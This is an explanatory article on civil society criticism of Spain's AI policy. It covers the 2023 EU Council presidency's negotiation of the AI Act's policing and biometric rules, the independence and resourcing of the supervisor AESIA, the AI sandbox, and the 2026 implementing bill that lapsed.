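# Civil society criticism of Spain's AI policy: the Council presidency, the supervisory agency AESIA and the AI sandbox

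## Who are the critics, and what were they responding to?

From 2022 on, Spanish civil society organisations and some European ones criticised how Spain's government negotiated the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and how it built its own system for supervising AI. Many of the Spanish groups worked through a coalition called IA Ciudadana ("citizen AI"). Spain drew more of this criticism than most member states because in 2023 it chaired the talks among EU governments on the final text of the Act, founded a national AI supervisor before the Act required one, and prepared a programme in which companies would test their systems against rules still under negotiation.

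### The AI Act and how the EU agreed it

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) applies directly in every member state and imposes stricter duties on AI systems that could do more harm. The documentation service of the Congreso de los Diputados, Spain's lower house, distinguishes four tiers in its dossier on the *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026): prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with specific transparency duties, and applications of limited or minimal risk.

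*El Gobierno da luz verde al anteproyecto de ley* (2025), from the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, gives examples of the Act's tiers. The Act bans scoring people on their social behaviour to refuse them a loan or a grant, and using their faces to sort them by race or political leaning. High-risk systems include safety components in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, as well as systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, among them biometrics, education, employment, credit, policing, migration and the courts. Their makers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and records, and provide for human oversight. The main duty for deepfakes is to label them.

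Remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance, for example by their faces) spans the top two tiers. In live ("real-time") use, the police compare the faces of passers-by with a database as cameras film them, and can stop someone on the spot. In retrospective use, they run the same comparison later on recordings. The final Act prohibits live use by the police in publicly accessible places, except for a few listed purposes. It classifies retrospective use as high-risk and permits it under conditions. The distinction matters less to someone who attended a demonstration, because the police can still identify that person from recordings a week later.

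The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council of the EU, which represents the 27 national governments, settled its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. Negotiators for the two institutions then worked out a common text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. Member states take turns chairing the Council for six months each, and Spain held this presidency from July to December 2023.

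In a trilogue, the presidency negotiates for all 27 governments under a mandate from Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors in Brussels, and must bring any deal back to them. A deal needs a qualified majority of at least 15 states with at least 65% of the EU's population, so the presidency cannot impose a clause that most governments reject or give up one that they insist on. But it drafts the compromise texts, decides which articles to take up and when, and tells the ambassadors how far it thinks Parliament will move. Blame is hard to assign because a clause in a Spanish compromise paper may have been what Spain wanted, or only what it thought enough governments would accept, and outsiders could not watch the meetings to find out.

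### Spain's three projects and the office that ran them

The first project was the presidency. Spain wanted a deal on the Act before the end of 2023, according to the law firm Linklaters' *Spanish EU presidency and the AI Act*, and the government promised a text that would protect fundamental rights without undermining innovation. Executives from 160 companies had just warned in an open letter that the Act might undermine innovation. So the presidency was under pressure from both industry and rights groups, and Spain also had a general election on 23 July. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023.

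Royal decrees established the legal basis for the other two projects during the same six months. The first, of 22 August 2023, approved the statute of the new supervisor, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA). The second, of 8 November, set up the sandbox, a supervised programme in which organisations test AI systems against the rules with the authority's help. It had to refer to the proposal for an AI Act because there was no final text yet. The ministry opened its call for participants only in December 2024, for up to 12 high-risk systems over a year.

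A single office, the Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence (SEDIA), handled all three. The government created it in 2020 inside Nadia Calviño's economy ministry, and Carme Artigas led it through the 2023 negotiations. This gave civil society groups one office to approach, but it also meant that the officials responsible for promoting AI in Spain were negotiating the limits on it and designing the body that would enforce them.

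The leadership changed soon afterwards, leaving other people to carry out anything that Artigas or Calviño had promised the groups. In November 2023, a few weeks before the last trilogue, SEDIA moved to a new digital ministry under José Luis Escrivá, and Artigas left at the end of the year. Óscar López replaced Escrivá in September 2024 and was still the minister in March 2026, when Table.Media's *IPCEI-AI* (2026) reported on his meeting with his German counterpart.

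SEDIA kept its central role in the AI bill that the government sent to parliament in 2026. One of its directorates would have become the notifying authority for Annex III systems, overseeing the bodies that certify those systems. According to the bill's explanatory text, published by the Congreso de los Diputados, SEDIA would also have proposed new supervisors to the cabinet whenever the EU added to the lists of prohibited or high-risk systems.

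### IA Ciudadana

The coalition grew out of joint letters. In September 2022 seven Spanish groups drafted the first, *Organizaciones de la sociedad civil reclamamos nuestra participación en la Agencia Estatal* (2022), in which they asked for a part in designing AESIA. The drafters were Lafede.cat, Algorace, Fundación Eticas, Civio, Algorights, Komons and the Observatorio de Trabajo, Algoritmos y Sociedad. Almost fifty other organisations signed. Digital rights groups were a minority among them, alongside the consumer federation CECU, SOS Racisme Catalunya, archivists, parents' associations, a domestic workers' collective and a Barcelona taxi drivers' association. A second open letter, about the AI Act and the coming presidency, followed in May 2023. The groups say SEDIA met IA Ciudadana in both months.

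By October 2023 the coalition had 16 member organisations and a separate category of observers. Not everyone who signed in 2022 can be counted as a member. CECU's membership is certain, because the European AI & Society Fund's *New grantees start work to put social justice at the heart* mentions the federation's role in the coalition. Lafede.cat, a Catalan federation of organisations working for global justice, hosted the coalition's October statement on its website in three languages.

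The clearest evidence of funding comes from the same fund, which gave CECU €15,280 to work on putting the AI Act into practice, with a focus on fundamental rights impact assessments. These are studies, done before a high-risk system is used, of how it may affect people's rights. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for transparency in public administration, received €77,000 to work on the accountability of AI systems in Spain, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations*. Both grants were for the organisations' own projects, and no funder of the coalition itself has come to light.

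It is also unclear whether the coalition still does anything together. When the fund described the grant for implementing the Act, it referred to CECU's role in the coalition as current, but no joint statement from 2025 or 2026 is known. Individual groups remained active. In January 2025, Civio took its case for access to BOSCO, the program that determines who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills, to the Supreme Court, and in March it argued for a public register of algorithms. Criticism of Spanish policy in 2025 and 2026 is better credited to the organisation that voiced it than to IA Ciudadana.

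### The statement of October 2023

The coalition gave its fullest account of itself in a declaration issued on 5 October 2023, halfway through the presidency (IA Ciudadana, 2023). It said its aim was to give society more room to take part in regulating AI. To that end, it demanded that the bodies that regulate AI publish what they do, what is on their agendas and how citizens can take part.

Two further demands concerned high-risk systems. The draft Act had come to let a company decide for itself that its product was not high-risk, even if it fell in an Annex III area. The coalition blamed big technology companies for this, compared it to letting the wolf decide whether to look after the hens, and wanted every listed system to count as high-risk automatically. It also wanted a fundamental rights impact assessment before any high-risk system went into use, with the affected groups taking part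 and the results made public.

The coalition's last demand was a ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces, profiling to predict crime, profiling of migrants, emotion recognition, and AI that could manipulate people in vulnerable situations. It did not distinguish between live and retrospective biometric identification.

The coalition got part of what it asked for. The final Act still lets a company conclude that a system in an Annex III area poses no significant risk, provided that it documents its reasons and the system does not profile people. Impact assessments became compulsory, but mainly for public bodies and some private users such as banks and insurers, and the Act does not require them to involve affected groups or publish the full results. The ministry's summary shows that some of the bans are narrow. The ban on inferring emotions covers workplaces and schools, the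 ban on predicting crime has legal exceptions, and migration systems are classed as high-risk rather than prohibited. These outcomes do not show how much influence Spain had.

The declaration is mild about Spain. IA Ciudadana called it noteworthy that the country had made itself a reference point in AI, citing AESIA and the sandbox as evidence. This was closer to acknowledgement than praise, and the coalition also offered to work with the authorities. The 2022 letter was warmer, and "celebrated" the creation of AESIA as a historic opportunity. Neither text opposed Spain's projects as such. The groups wanted to take part in them, and in October 2023 they addressed their demands on the Act to lawmakers in general, without accusing the presidency of anything.

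### The European groups

Several organisations that work across Europe followed the same negotiations: European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels network of digital rights groups; the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL); AlgorithmWatch, from Berlin; Amnesty International; and Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in the EU. They addressed most of their complaints to the Council as a whole. Its 27 governments had agreed the position on police use of AI, much of it before Spain took the chair, so the groups' objections to that position are criticisms of Spain only where they concern something the presidency did.

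The Spanish and European groups overlapped. EDRi, ECNL and Statewatch signed the Spanish letter of 2022, and CECU works with EDRi's core group on AI. The European and Spanish groups differ in reach and funding. EDRi received €120,000 for two years in January 2026, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Grantee Database*, and coordinates a group of organisations that will monitor how member states enforce the Act. The complaints about AESIA and the sandbox came mainly from the Spanish groups.

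### The 2026 AI bill

Under the AI Act, each member state names its own supervisors and writes its own rules on penalties. Spain tried to do this with an organic law, which needs an absolute majority in Congress. The cabinet approved a first draft on 11 March 2025 and put it on an urgent track, but the government approved the bill itself only 14 months later, in May 2026. On 8 June the governing board of Congress sent the bill to the committee on the economy, trade and digital transformation, with amendments due by 30 June. The official bulletin published it on 12 June.

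The bill had 41 articles. It assigned the supervision of biometric systems and border management to the Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD), and the supervision of AI in the courts to the judiciary's governing council. It left AESIA most of the rest, apart from areas such as finance and product safety that already had a regulator.

The AI bill never reached a final vote. On 5 October 2026 Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called a general election for 29 November, and the dissolution of parliament made the bill lapse, as González Senosiain (2026) pointed out three days later in *La IA ya no está en el horizonte*. Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) counted 89 government bills and 220 other proposals pending at the dissolution, and Congress can debate any of them again only if someone reintroduces it.

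As of December 2026, Spain has no law implementing the AI Act. The Act still binds companies and public bodies directly, and AESIA still has its 2023 statute, but the national rules on who supervises what and how to fine offenders are back at the start of the legislative process. Italy passed an AI law in September 2025 and Germany passed an implementing law in July 2026, while France and Ireland still had bills under way in August.

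The new Congress first meets on 23 December, and the conservative Partido Popular and the far-right Vox together have an absolute majority in it, according to El Plural's *Así será el nuevo Congreso* (2026). The King then consults the parties and Congress votes on a prime minister, as Europa Press' *Las fechas clave tras las elecciones* (2026) sets out. Until then Sánchez's cabinet is a caretaker government, which Spanish law bars from sending bills to parliament.

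## Did the Spanish presidency concede too much on facial recognition and policing?

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban most of the police uses of AI that the rights groups objected to. Six months later, with Spain negotiating for the EU governments, Parliament accepted a law that permits many of those uses under conditions. The charges against the presidency itself are hard to judge because several other governments wanted wider police powers than Spain proposed.

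### The letter of May 2023

On 17 May 2023, six weeks before Spain took the chair, 61 organisations wrote to the incoming presidency. Eight Spanish groups drafted the letter, and the signatories in Statewatch's *Open Letter to the Spanish Presidency of the Council* (2023) include Amnesty International, EDRi, Oxfam Intermón and a federation of journalists' unions. They made five demands:

- a longer list of banned uses;
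- automatic high-risk status for every system in an Annex III area;
- a public register of high-risk systems and of all AI used by public authorities, with published impact assessments that involve the people affected;
- rights to an explanation, to complain, to go to court and to seek collective redress;
- technical standards that stay out of fundamental rights questions, and money for civil society to help write them.

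Most of the bans they wanted were ones that IA Ciudadana would repeat in October. They also wanted to ban biometric categorisation (sorting people by traits such as ethnicity, based on their faces or bodies) and AI lie detectors at borders. Their ban on remote biometric identification would cover live and retrospective use by anyone, without exceptions.

They asked for a high-level meeting before 1 July and for assurances about how the government would protect fundamental rights in the final text. It is unclear whether SEDIA's meeting with IA Ciudadana that month was the one they had asked for, or whether they got any assurances.

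### How the positions moved

The letter's first demand was awkward for the presidency because the governments it was about to represent had already agreed on the opposite. In December 2022 they had widened the exceptions in the Commission's proposal. Under their version, according to heise online's *AI Regulation*, police, border and asylum officers could have used live identification on anyone who refused to identify themselves at a check or could not prove who they were. Prisons and border control areas would not have counted as public spaces. CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, pointed out that the governments also exempted police and migration authorities from some duties for high-risk systems.

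By contrast, Parliament backed a full ban on live identification in June 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. Eunews (2023) reports that it also wanted to ban emotion recognition at borders, at work and in education, and predictive policing based on a person's profile, location or past offences.

On 3 November, a month before the last trilogue, the offices of Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, circulated a text that gave up the full ban on live biometric identification and allowed it under strict conditions. The presidency had already proposed something similar, according to ID Tech's *Compromise AI Act Would Drop Biometric Ban* (2023), which relied on reporting by Euractiv. Police could search for suspects in listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least five years, as Biometric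 Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* explained. In return, Parliament would get bans on scraping faces from the internet, on inferring sensitive traits from biometric data, and on emotion recognition at work and in education.

On 24 November the presidency sent its provisions on law enforcement to the ambassadors in Coreper, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act negotiations enter critical stretch* (2023). Four days later 16 organisations issued a statement, summarised in EDRi's *Civil society statement* (2023). They called for a full ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces, no arbitrary exemptions for police, migration control or national security, and public accountability for the riskiest systems. They addressed the Council and its member states and did not single out Spain.

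By then a full ban was unlikely. Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues*, written with other groups before the last round, cited leaked documents in which both the Council and Parliament were ready to settle for banning only live use by the police, with wide exceptions.

The last trilogue began at 3pm on 6 December with a 22-hour session, in which negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose AI models. Agence Europe reported that they discussed banned practices and national security in the second session, on 8 December, and reached a deal shortly before midnight. The news agency headed that part of its report "Victory for the EU Council on security issues".

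### What the governments tabled and what became law

The text the Council tabled during the trilogue is public because Henning printed it in full in *The Member States’ Wish List*, on the German news site netzpolitik.org. The table compares that text with the final Act.

| Issue | Text tabled by the Council | Final Act | Who gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police | Three permitted purposes, with a judge's approval; in an emergency, police may start first and ask within 48 hours | Similar purposes; a judge or an independent authority approves; 24 hours in an emergency | Mostly Parliament |
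| Crimes that justify a live search for a suspect | 19 types, if the maximum sentence is at least four years | 16 types, same threshold | Governments on the list, Parliament on the threshold |
| Retrospective identification | High-risk; users notify the supervisors | High-risk; police need approval to search for a suspect, with an exception for first identification | Both |
| Emotion recognition | Ban at work and in education only | Same | Parliament |
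| Predictive policing | Ban on putting someone under investigation solely because of a prediction | Ban on predicting that someone will offend solely from their profile or personality | Both |
| Biometric categorisation | Ban on sorting by race, religion, politics and similar traits, unless linked to a specific crime | Ban without that exception, but with a carve-out for some police sorting of biometric data | Mostly the governments |
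| National security | States keep their powers; only military and defence systems fall outside the Act | Systems used exclusively for national security also fall outside it | Parliament |
| Register of police systems | Closed to the public | Closed to the public | Parliament |

The governments dropped computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods from the list of crimes. But the threshold fell from a five-year maximum sentence in the November text to four years, which covers more offences. The European Commission's *Recital 33* justifies the threshold as a way to ensure that an offence is serious enough to warrant live identification.

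The final text is also tighter than the Council's in some less visible ways. The Council would have let police search for any person during a criminal investigation. The final version, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 5*, limits this to a person suspected of an offence. The Council also wanted to let police postpone the fundamental rights impact assessment in an emergency. The final text doesn't allow this, though it does let them postpone registering the system.

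The governments got more on national security than they had proposed. France led on this point and had told Coreper in November 2022 that the national security exclusion must stay "at all costs". It is harder to blame the presidency for the closed register, because the proposed text labels it a compromise proposal from the Commission. However, Amnesty International and its partners reported that member states had insisted on secrecy.

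### A search for an armed robber

Suppose police in Valencia have a photograph of an armed robber and want to search for his face in the live camera feeds at the main railway station. The search would be legal only if Spain had a law that allowed such searches and set out the procedure. Spain has no such law, so the search would be illegal today.

If Spain passed such a law, the police would first have to check that the crime qualified. Armed robbery would, because it is on the list and its maximum sentence under the Spanish criminal code, five years in prison, meets the threshold. The police could use the cameras only to find the suspect, not to pick out everyone with a criminal record. They would have to weigh the harm he might do against the effect on the thousands of travellers whose faces the system would scan. They would also need a completed impact assessment and an entry in the closed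 register.

Then they would ask a judge, or an independent authority whose decisions are binding, to approve the search for a set time and place. If they could not wait, they could start the search and ask for approval within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refused, officers would have to stop at once and delete the results. A match alone would not justify a decision that harmed the man legally. They would also have to report the search to the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority.

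If the police wait and search the station's recordings the next morning, far fewer conditions apply. The Act does not limit these searches to listed crimes, set a minimum sentence or require a special national law. Police can ask for approval up to 48 hours after they start. They need no approval to identify an unknown robber for the first time, as long as they work from objective facts tied to the crime. This is why the groups treated retrospective identification as being as dangerous as live identification.

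### How Spain behaved in the chair

The best evidence of what Spain itself wanted comes from leaked minutes. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, examined more than 100 documents from Coreper meetings for the journalism group Investigate Europe. In October 2023 the Spanish ambassador told colleagues that predictive policing was "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement". Spain had a stake in this because it and the Netherlands are the only EU countries that admit to using such systems. Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland took a similar position a month later.

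This looks like Spain's own preference as well as a chair's summary of the Council members' views. But Spain did not get everything it proposed. Its text would have banned only criminal investigations that rest solely on a prediction. The final Act bans the prediction itself if it rests solely on profiling or personality traits. Police can still use software that forecasts where crime will happen or that supports an officer's own assessment of the facts.

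On most other points in the minutes, the pressure came from other member states. In late November, France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary wanted more crimes on the list for live identification. Greece demanded an explicit exclusion for prisons and border zones. Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia resisted wider bans on police use. Spain would probably have lost its majority if it had defended Parliament's bans in full. That does not excuse every clause, but Spain probably could not have met the demands in the letter of May 2023.

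ECNL's *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) accused the presidency of pressing Parliament in the trilogue, after a night without sleep, to accept far-reaching compromises on policing and national security that preparatory meetings had not covered. An official who was in the room similarly told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators were exhausted and reached the bans only at 6am. Spain was also in a hurry to finish before the 2024 European elections and before Hungary took over the Council presidency that July.

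But Parliament did not agree to the exceptions that morning. Talks broke off at 1pm on 7 December and resumed at 9am the next day, so Parliament's negotiators had 20 hours away from the table before the deal. Henning reports that they drew up counter-demands with more bans. The claim that the compromises were new is only partly right. According to a note in the tabled text, the article on live identification resulted from many discussions with Parliament, but the clauses on predictive policing and biometric categorisation have no such note.

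Spain may also have had help inside Parliament. According to Henning, Iratxe García Pérez, the Spanish leader of the Social Democrats there, supported the Council's demands at least for a while. Her party was in government in Spain and wanted a successful presidency. Benifei, from the same political group, opposed the demands, but the liberal Tudorache backed them for a time.

The best-supported charge in the sources concerns the weeks after the deal. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reports that in January 2024 Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who had followed the talks for her political group, called it "unspeakable" that the presidency had made sure the legal text departed from the agreement on crucial points. Her party objected most to the rules on biometric recognition in public spaces.

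Parliament announced in December that police could use retrospective identification only to look for suspects in serious crimes. The final Act allows it for any criminal offence. Galaxus' *EU draft law promoting facial recognition*, an article in an online retailer's magazine and so a weak source, attributes the change to a draft from the presidency that removed the list of crimes. It adds that the Council's announcement of the deal had left out the limit to serious crimes. Parliament and the Council may therefore have understood the deal differently from the start, and there was no finished legal text on 8 December to settle the matter. Parliament still approved the final text in March 2024.

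For the government, Carme Artigas called the deal "a historical achievement" and said that it addressed a global challenge. Her statement, as quoted by Agence Europe, did not mention the police exceptions. The government came closer to defending them in May 2026, when slides published by La Moncloa (2026), the prime minister's office, described live identification as banned except in critical cases and with a court order. That is a fair summary of the rule for live use, although the Act also accepts authorisation from an independent authority instead of a court, but it does not address the complaint about recordings.

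### Were the first reactions right?

CECU and ECNL both responded within days, before anyone outside the talks had seen a final text. In *El Reglamento de IA no protegerá adecuadamente a las personas consumidoras*, CECU was right that companies could go on using emotion recognition on their customers and that people would gain a way to complain to public authorities. But it overstated what had been lost when it said that MEPs had recommended a total ban on both live and retrospective identification. As Henning explains, Parliament had asked for retrospective searches to require a judge's approval.

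ECNL was right to fear secrecy, because police do not have to enter their systems in the public register or publish summaries of their impact assessments. It was too pessimistic about developers who decide that their own system is not high-risk, since they must register the system as well as document that decision. ECNL also worried that the Act might set no criteria for impact assessments. The Act does set some, but they are thin.

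Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (April 2024), a joint analysis of the near-final text, is a better guide. One of its contributors came from Lafede.cat and Algorights, two of the groups behind the letter to the presidency. The analysis found that users of high-risk systems must list the risks to people but have no explicit duty to judge whether those risks are acceptable, and that negotiators had removed, late in the talks, the requirement to consult outsiders. It also argued that allowing retrospective identification on suspicion of any crime set a lower bar than existing EU data protection law.

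### Do the exceptions allow anything by themselves?

Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that an exception in the Act does not necessarily make a practice legal. National constitutions and other laws still protect people. His point is strong for live identification because member states can choose whether to adopt the exceptions, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, and a country that does nothing keeps the full ban on police use.

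The argument is weaker for systems that the Act does not cover. A government that uses facial recognition exclusively for national security need not meet any of the Act's conditions, whether or not it has passed a law on live identification. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical issues of AI in Brussels, also doubted in the same article that national safeguards would help much, since oversight usually begins after the harm and the people most affected often cannot complain. Amnesty International and its partners also feared that, by describing lawful uses, the Act could encourage governments to legalise live facial recognition for the first time.

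### What Spain has done since

Spain at first planned to use the option. The March 2025 draft law from the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *Anteproyecto de Ley para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, had a chapter on live identification. The chapter listed the cases in which police could use it, gave the administrative courts the power to authorise each use, and set a procedure for applications and reports.

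The bill that the government sent to parliament in 2026 omitted the chapter, and the bill's explanatory text gives no reason. In the version published by the Congreso de los Diputados, no article permitted live identification or named a court to approve it. The bill only set penalties. Using live identification without authorisation, or failing to request authorisation within 24 hours in an emergency, would have been a serious offence. Failing to seek approval for a retrospective search would have been a minor offence, the lowest of three grades. The two articles setting these penalties and a clause on elections were the only parts that needed the rank of organic law.

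The penalties would have had little force against the police in any case. The bill allowed fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of a company's turnover for serious offences, but public bodies would have received a warning and an order to correct the problem. Individual officers could still have faced disciplinary action.

The bill lapsed when parliament was dissolved, so the ban on live identification by the police, which has applied since 2 February 2025 (ESMARTCITY, 2025), remains intact. A future government would have to pass a law to use the exceptions.

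The rules for searching recordings take effect later. In 2026 the EU amended the Act, describing the changes as targeted fixes for problems in applying the law (Council of the EU, 2026). One change postponed the duties on high-risk systems from August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III areas, which include biometrics and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for other high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until December 2027, the AI Act does not oblige Spanish police to get approval before they search recordings for a face, and only data protection law and the ordinary rules of criminal procedure limit these searches.

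## Is AESIA independent, well resourced and open to the public?

In September 2022, while AESIA was still only a plan, the Spanish groups asked the government in a letter to involve civil society in designing the agency and setting its aims. Fair Trials published the letter in English as *Civil society organizations claim our role to the Spanish Agency*. The groups wanted AESIA to be independent, and open about its structure, membership and remit. They wanted it to concentrate on the public bodies and companies that develop and use algorithms, and to hold them to account for discrimination. They also asked for formal channels of dialogue with the government.

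A few weeks later Carme Artigas met several of their representatives. According to AlgorithmWatch's *What to expect from Europe's first AI oversight agency* (2023), attendees said she offered fine words but refused them a role in the design. Four months later the government had not contacted them again. The article includes no reply from Artigas on this point. One signatory, OdiseIA, did take part in the wider project. The association, which studies the social impact of AI, drafted guides for the sandbox with Deloitte under a government contract.

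### Who controls AESIA

AlgorithmWatch reported that in early 2023 Spain was promising a supervisor independent of the government. But the statute the cabinet approved that August, BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), ties AESIA closely to SEDIA. SEDIA's secretary of state automatically serves as AESIA's president. The president chairs the governing board, has the casting vote, can issue directives and proposes the director, whom the board appoints and can dismiss. The director answers to the president and must follow guidelines from the ministry. The statute sets no term for the director and lists no grounds for dismissal, although AESIA's first action plan, *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024), mentions a five-year term.

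The board has nine members. Besides the president and the director, four represent the digital ministry, one the finance ministry and one the industry ministry. The ninth is an AI expert who represents "the ecosystem". Two official advisory bodies propose this expert to the minister. Civil society has no seat of its own, though the expert could in principle come from one of the groups. The president may invite outsiders, who can speak but not vote.

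ESMARTCITY (2025) reported the same mix of ministry representatives and one expert at the board's February 2025 meeting in A Coruña. The action plan would have strengthened the government's hold on the board by adding seats for five more ministries, including the interior ministry, which is responsible for the national police, and by letting SEDIA choose the expert. As of May 2025, the statute had not been amended to include these changes.

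ESMARTCITY (2023) reported that AESIA's first board was formed in December 2023 with Artigas as chair. She had just finished negotiating the AI Act. In June 2024 the board chose Ignasi Belda as director from 106 applicants (ESMARTCITY, 2024). Belda left after about a year and a half, at his own request according to BOE's *Resolución de 24 de diciembre de 2025* (2026). A companion notice in the BOE (2026) records that the board then unanimously approved Alberto Gago, the candidate of its president, María González Veracruz, who was also the secretary of state and signed the notice. Gago took over on 7 January 2026. These documents show how few people outside the government have a say in the appointment, though nothing in them suggests that the ministry forced Belda out.

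Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. It does not forbid a ministry from chairing one, so AESIA's statute does not obviously break the Act. AESIA's independence depends on whether the ministry steers decisions on particular cases, and there is no known example of that. Outsiders would find it hard to check, because board members must keep the agency's business confidential and AESIA publishes only what its president considers relevant, beyond what the general transparency law and the rules on annual plans require.

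The Act is stricter about who supervises biometric systems in policing and border control, and high-risk systems in policing, migration and the courts. The supervisor must be a data protection authority or a body under equivalent conditions of independence. AESIA would struggle to qualify because its director has to follow the ministry's guidelines, whereas the staff of the data protection agency, the AEPD, may neither seek nor accept instructions from anyone.

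As far as is known, the government has not directly answered the complaint about the chair. The closest thing to an answer is a clause in the statute that promises "technical independence", based on the professionalism of the staff, and full autonomy in AESIA's work. This offers some protection when AESIA examines a private company, but less when it examines a system that belongs to its own ministry or to another ministry with a seat on the board. The statute also gives AESIA the job of stimulating the AI market, so the agency, like SEDIA, faces a conflict between promoting and policing AI.

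### The AEPD's objections to the 2026 bill

Besides dividing supervision between AESIA, the AEPD and the judiciary's governing council, the 2026 bill would have made AESIA the single contact point. The AEPD (2026) criticised this arrangement in a legal opinion on a draft of the bill. Its main complaint was that AESIA would gain power over authorities that the law requires to be independent. Among other things, the draft would have let AESIA:

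- coordinate the other supervisors, including through measures that might bind them;
- step in after serious incidents, even in areas that belonged to another authority;
- demand a yearly report on each authority's money and staff;
- run the only channel for anonymous tip-offs and pass them on to the others.

The AEPD welcomed a clause under which some joint decisions would not bind independent authorities, and wanted the same exemption for AESIA's coordination measures. It also objected to letting SEDIA's AI directorate penalise the bodies that certify AI systems, because the AEPD would itself be one of those bodies for some police and migration systems. These objections support the groups' complaint, since they show that Spain's data protection authority did not want to depend on AESIA, partly because AESIA lacks the AEPD's independence.

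But the AEPD suggested that the judiciary's council and the public prosecutor's office, rather than the AEPD itself, should supervise crime prediction, live identification and high-risk policing systems, because those two bodies already oversee data processing for judicial purposes. This argument is stronger for tools used in court than for police work that may never lead to a court case.

The government may have met some of these objections before the bill went to Congress, but it did not accept all of them. The AEPD wanted to drop the penalties for unauthorised live identification because the draft no longer contained any procedure for authorising it, but the bill kept the penalties. In June 2026, once the full text was public, ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported that the law worried the country's top data protection authority.

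### Money and staff

The 2023 state budget set aside €5 million for supervising AI. Carlos Ruiz de Toledo, a legal adviser to Artigas, told AlgorithmWatch that SEDIA wanted to increase the sum but needed the finance ministry's approval. One option was to let AESIA keep the fines it imposed. The government planned for about 40 staff, all state officials.

AESIA's action plan kept to roughly that scale. It provided for 23 people in the first year and 41 from 2024 on, unless the agency gained new responsibilities. Expected spending was €1.4 million in 2023 and €5 million in 2024, about half of it on staff. The department that investigates and supervises AI systems would start with a head, one specialist and a secretary.

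AESIA is small for the work the government intended it to do. In its impact assessment for the draft bill, the government estimated no extra cost to the budget, on the grounds that other supervisors could turn to AESIA for technical help and that AESIA already had staff for this. The AEPD replied that technical help would not cover complaints, inspections, incident reports or product recalls. It thought the draft broke the AI Act's requirement that states give their authorities enough money and staff.

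The AEPD had asked for 38 posts and €3 million for its own share of the work, and the newer draft added seven posts and €450,000. That makes 45 posts, more than AESIA's entire planned staff. The gap is striking, even though an authority asking for money has a reason to estimate high.

In August 2026, the cabinet allowed AESIA to sign agreements and contracts worth about €6.7 million over 2026 to 2028, according to Ministerio de Hacienda's *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto* (2026). They include €2 million for university chairs in AI, €1.5 million for a sandbox, €200,000 for an agreement on AI safety and €100,000 for case-management software. These sums are for particular projects, not the agency's total budget. It is unclear how many of the 41 planned posts AESIA has filled.

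Critics were concerned about the staff's backgrounds as well as their number. Judith Membrives, a digital rights activist, asked AlgorithmWatch how the agency could observe the social impact of AI without people trained in the humanities or social sciences. Ruiz de Toledo did not rule out bringing in outside professionals, but said this was hard to justify in a public body.

By 2024 SEDIA had shifted its position slightly, and ten of the 41 planned posts were for contract staff rather than career officials. The list of posts gives their grades and pay but not their disciplines. Membrives's argument also has a basis in law, because the final AI Act requires authorities to have staff who understand risks to fundamental rights as well as data and computing.

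SEDIA also hoped to save labour by automating much of the monitoring. It commissioned an online tool that would let companies assess their own systems and let AESIA monitor them. Amparo Alonso Betanzos, an AI researcher on the government's advisory council, told AlgorithmWatch that a program could check a system's data and variables, but that how people interact with it was harder to measure.

David Cabo, co-director of Civio, objected to SEDIA's use of contractors to build the agency. A December 2022 tender was for a contractor to define AESIA's internal processes and the professional profiles it needed. Cabo warned that unless the government hired civil servants to do this work, the knowledge would not stay in the agency. Miguel Valle del Olmo, SEDIA's deputy director for AI, explained that outside companies would work with Artigas' team on another part of the plan, including informal audits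 of high-risk systems, and hand the results to AESIA. His explanation does not answer Cabo's objection about keeping knowledge in the agency.

Cabo's concern is still relevant. The largest item in the August 2026 package, €2.25 million or a third of the total, pays for support with management tasks. The finance ministry calls it an *encargo*, a commission that Spanish public bodies normally give to state-owned companies, so the work may stay in the public sector, but AESIA's own staff would still not do it.

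### Can AESIA fine anyone?

El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reported in September that AESIA had held full power to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025. This is doubtful, because the AI Act's provisions on penalties took effect that month but depend on national rules. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026), Spanish authorities can punish only under a law that defines the offences, the penalties and the procedure, so a royal decree like AESIA's statute is not enough. The lapsed 2026 bill would have been that law.

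AESIA's other powers do not depend on the bill in the same way. Under its statute, the agency can already inspect and check AI systems, and its action plan also makes it responsible for handling complaints. But until the postponed duties on high-risk systems take effect, the bans are the most important rules in force.

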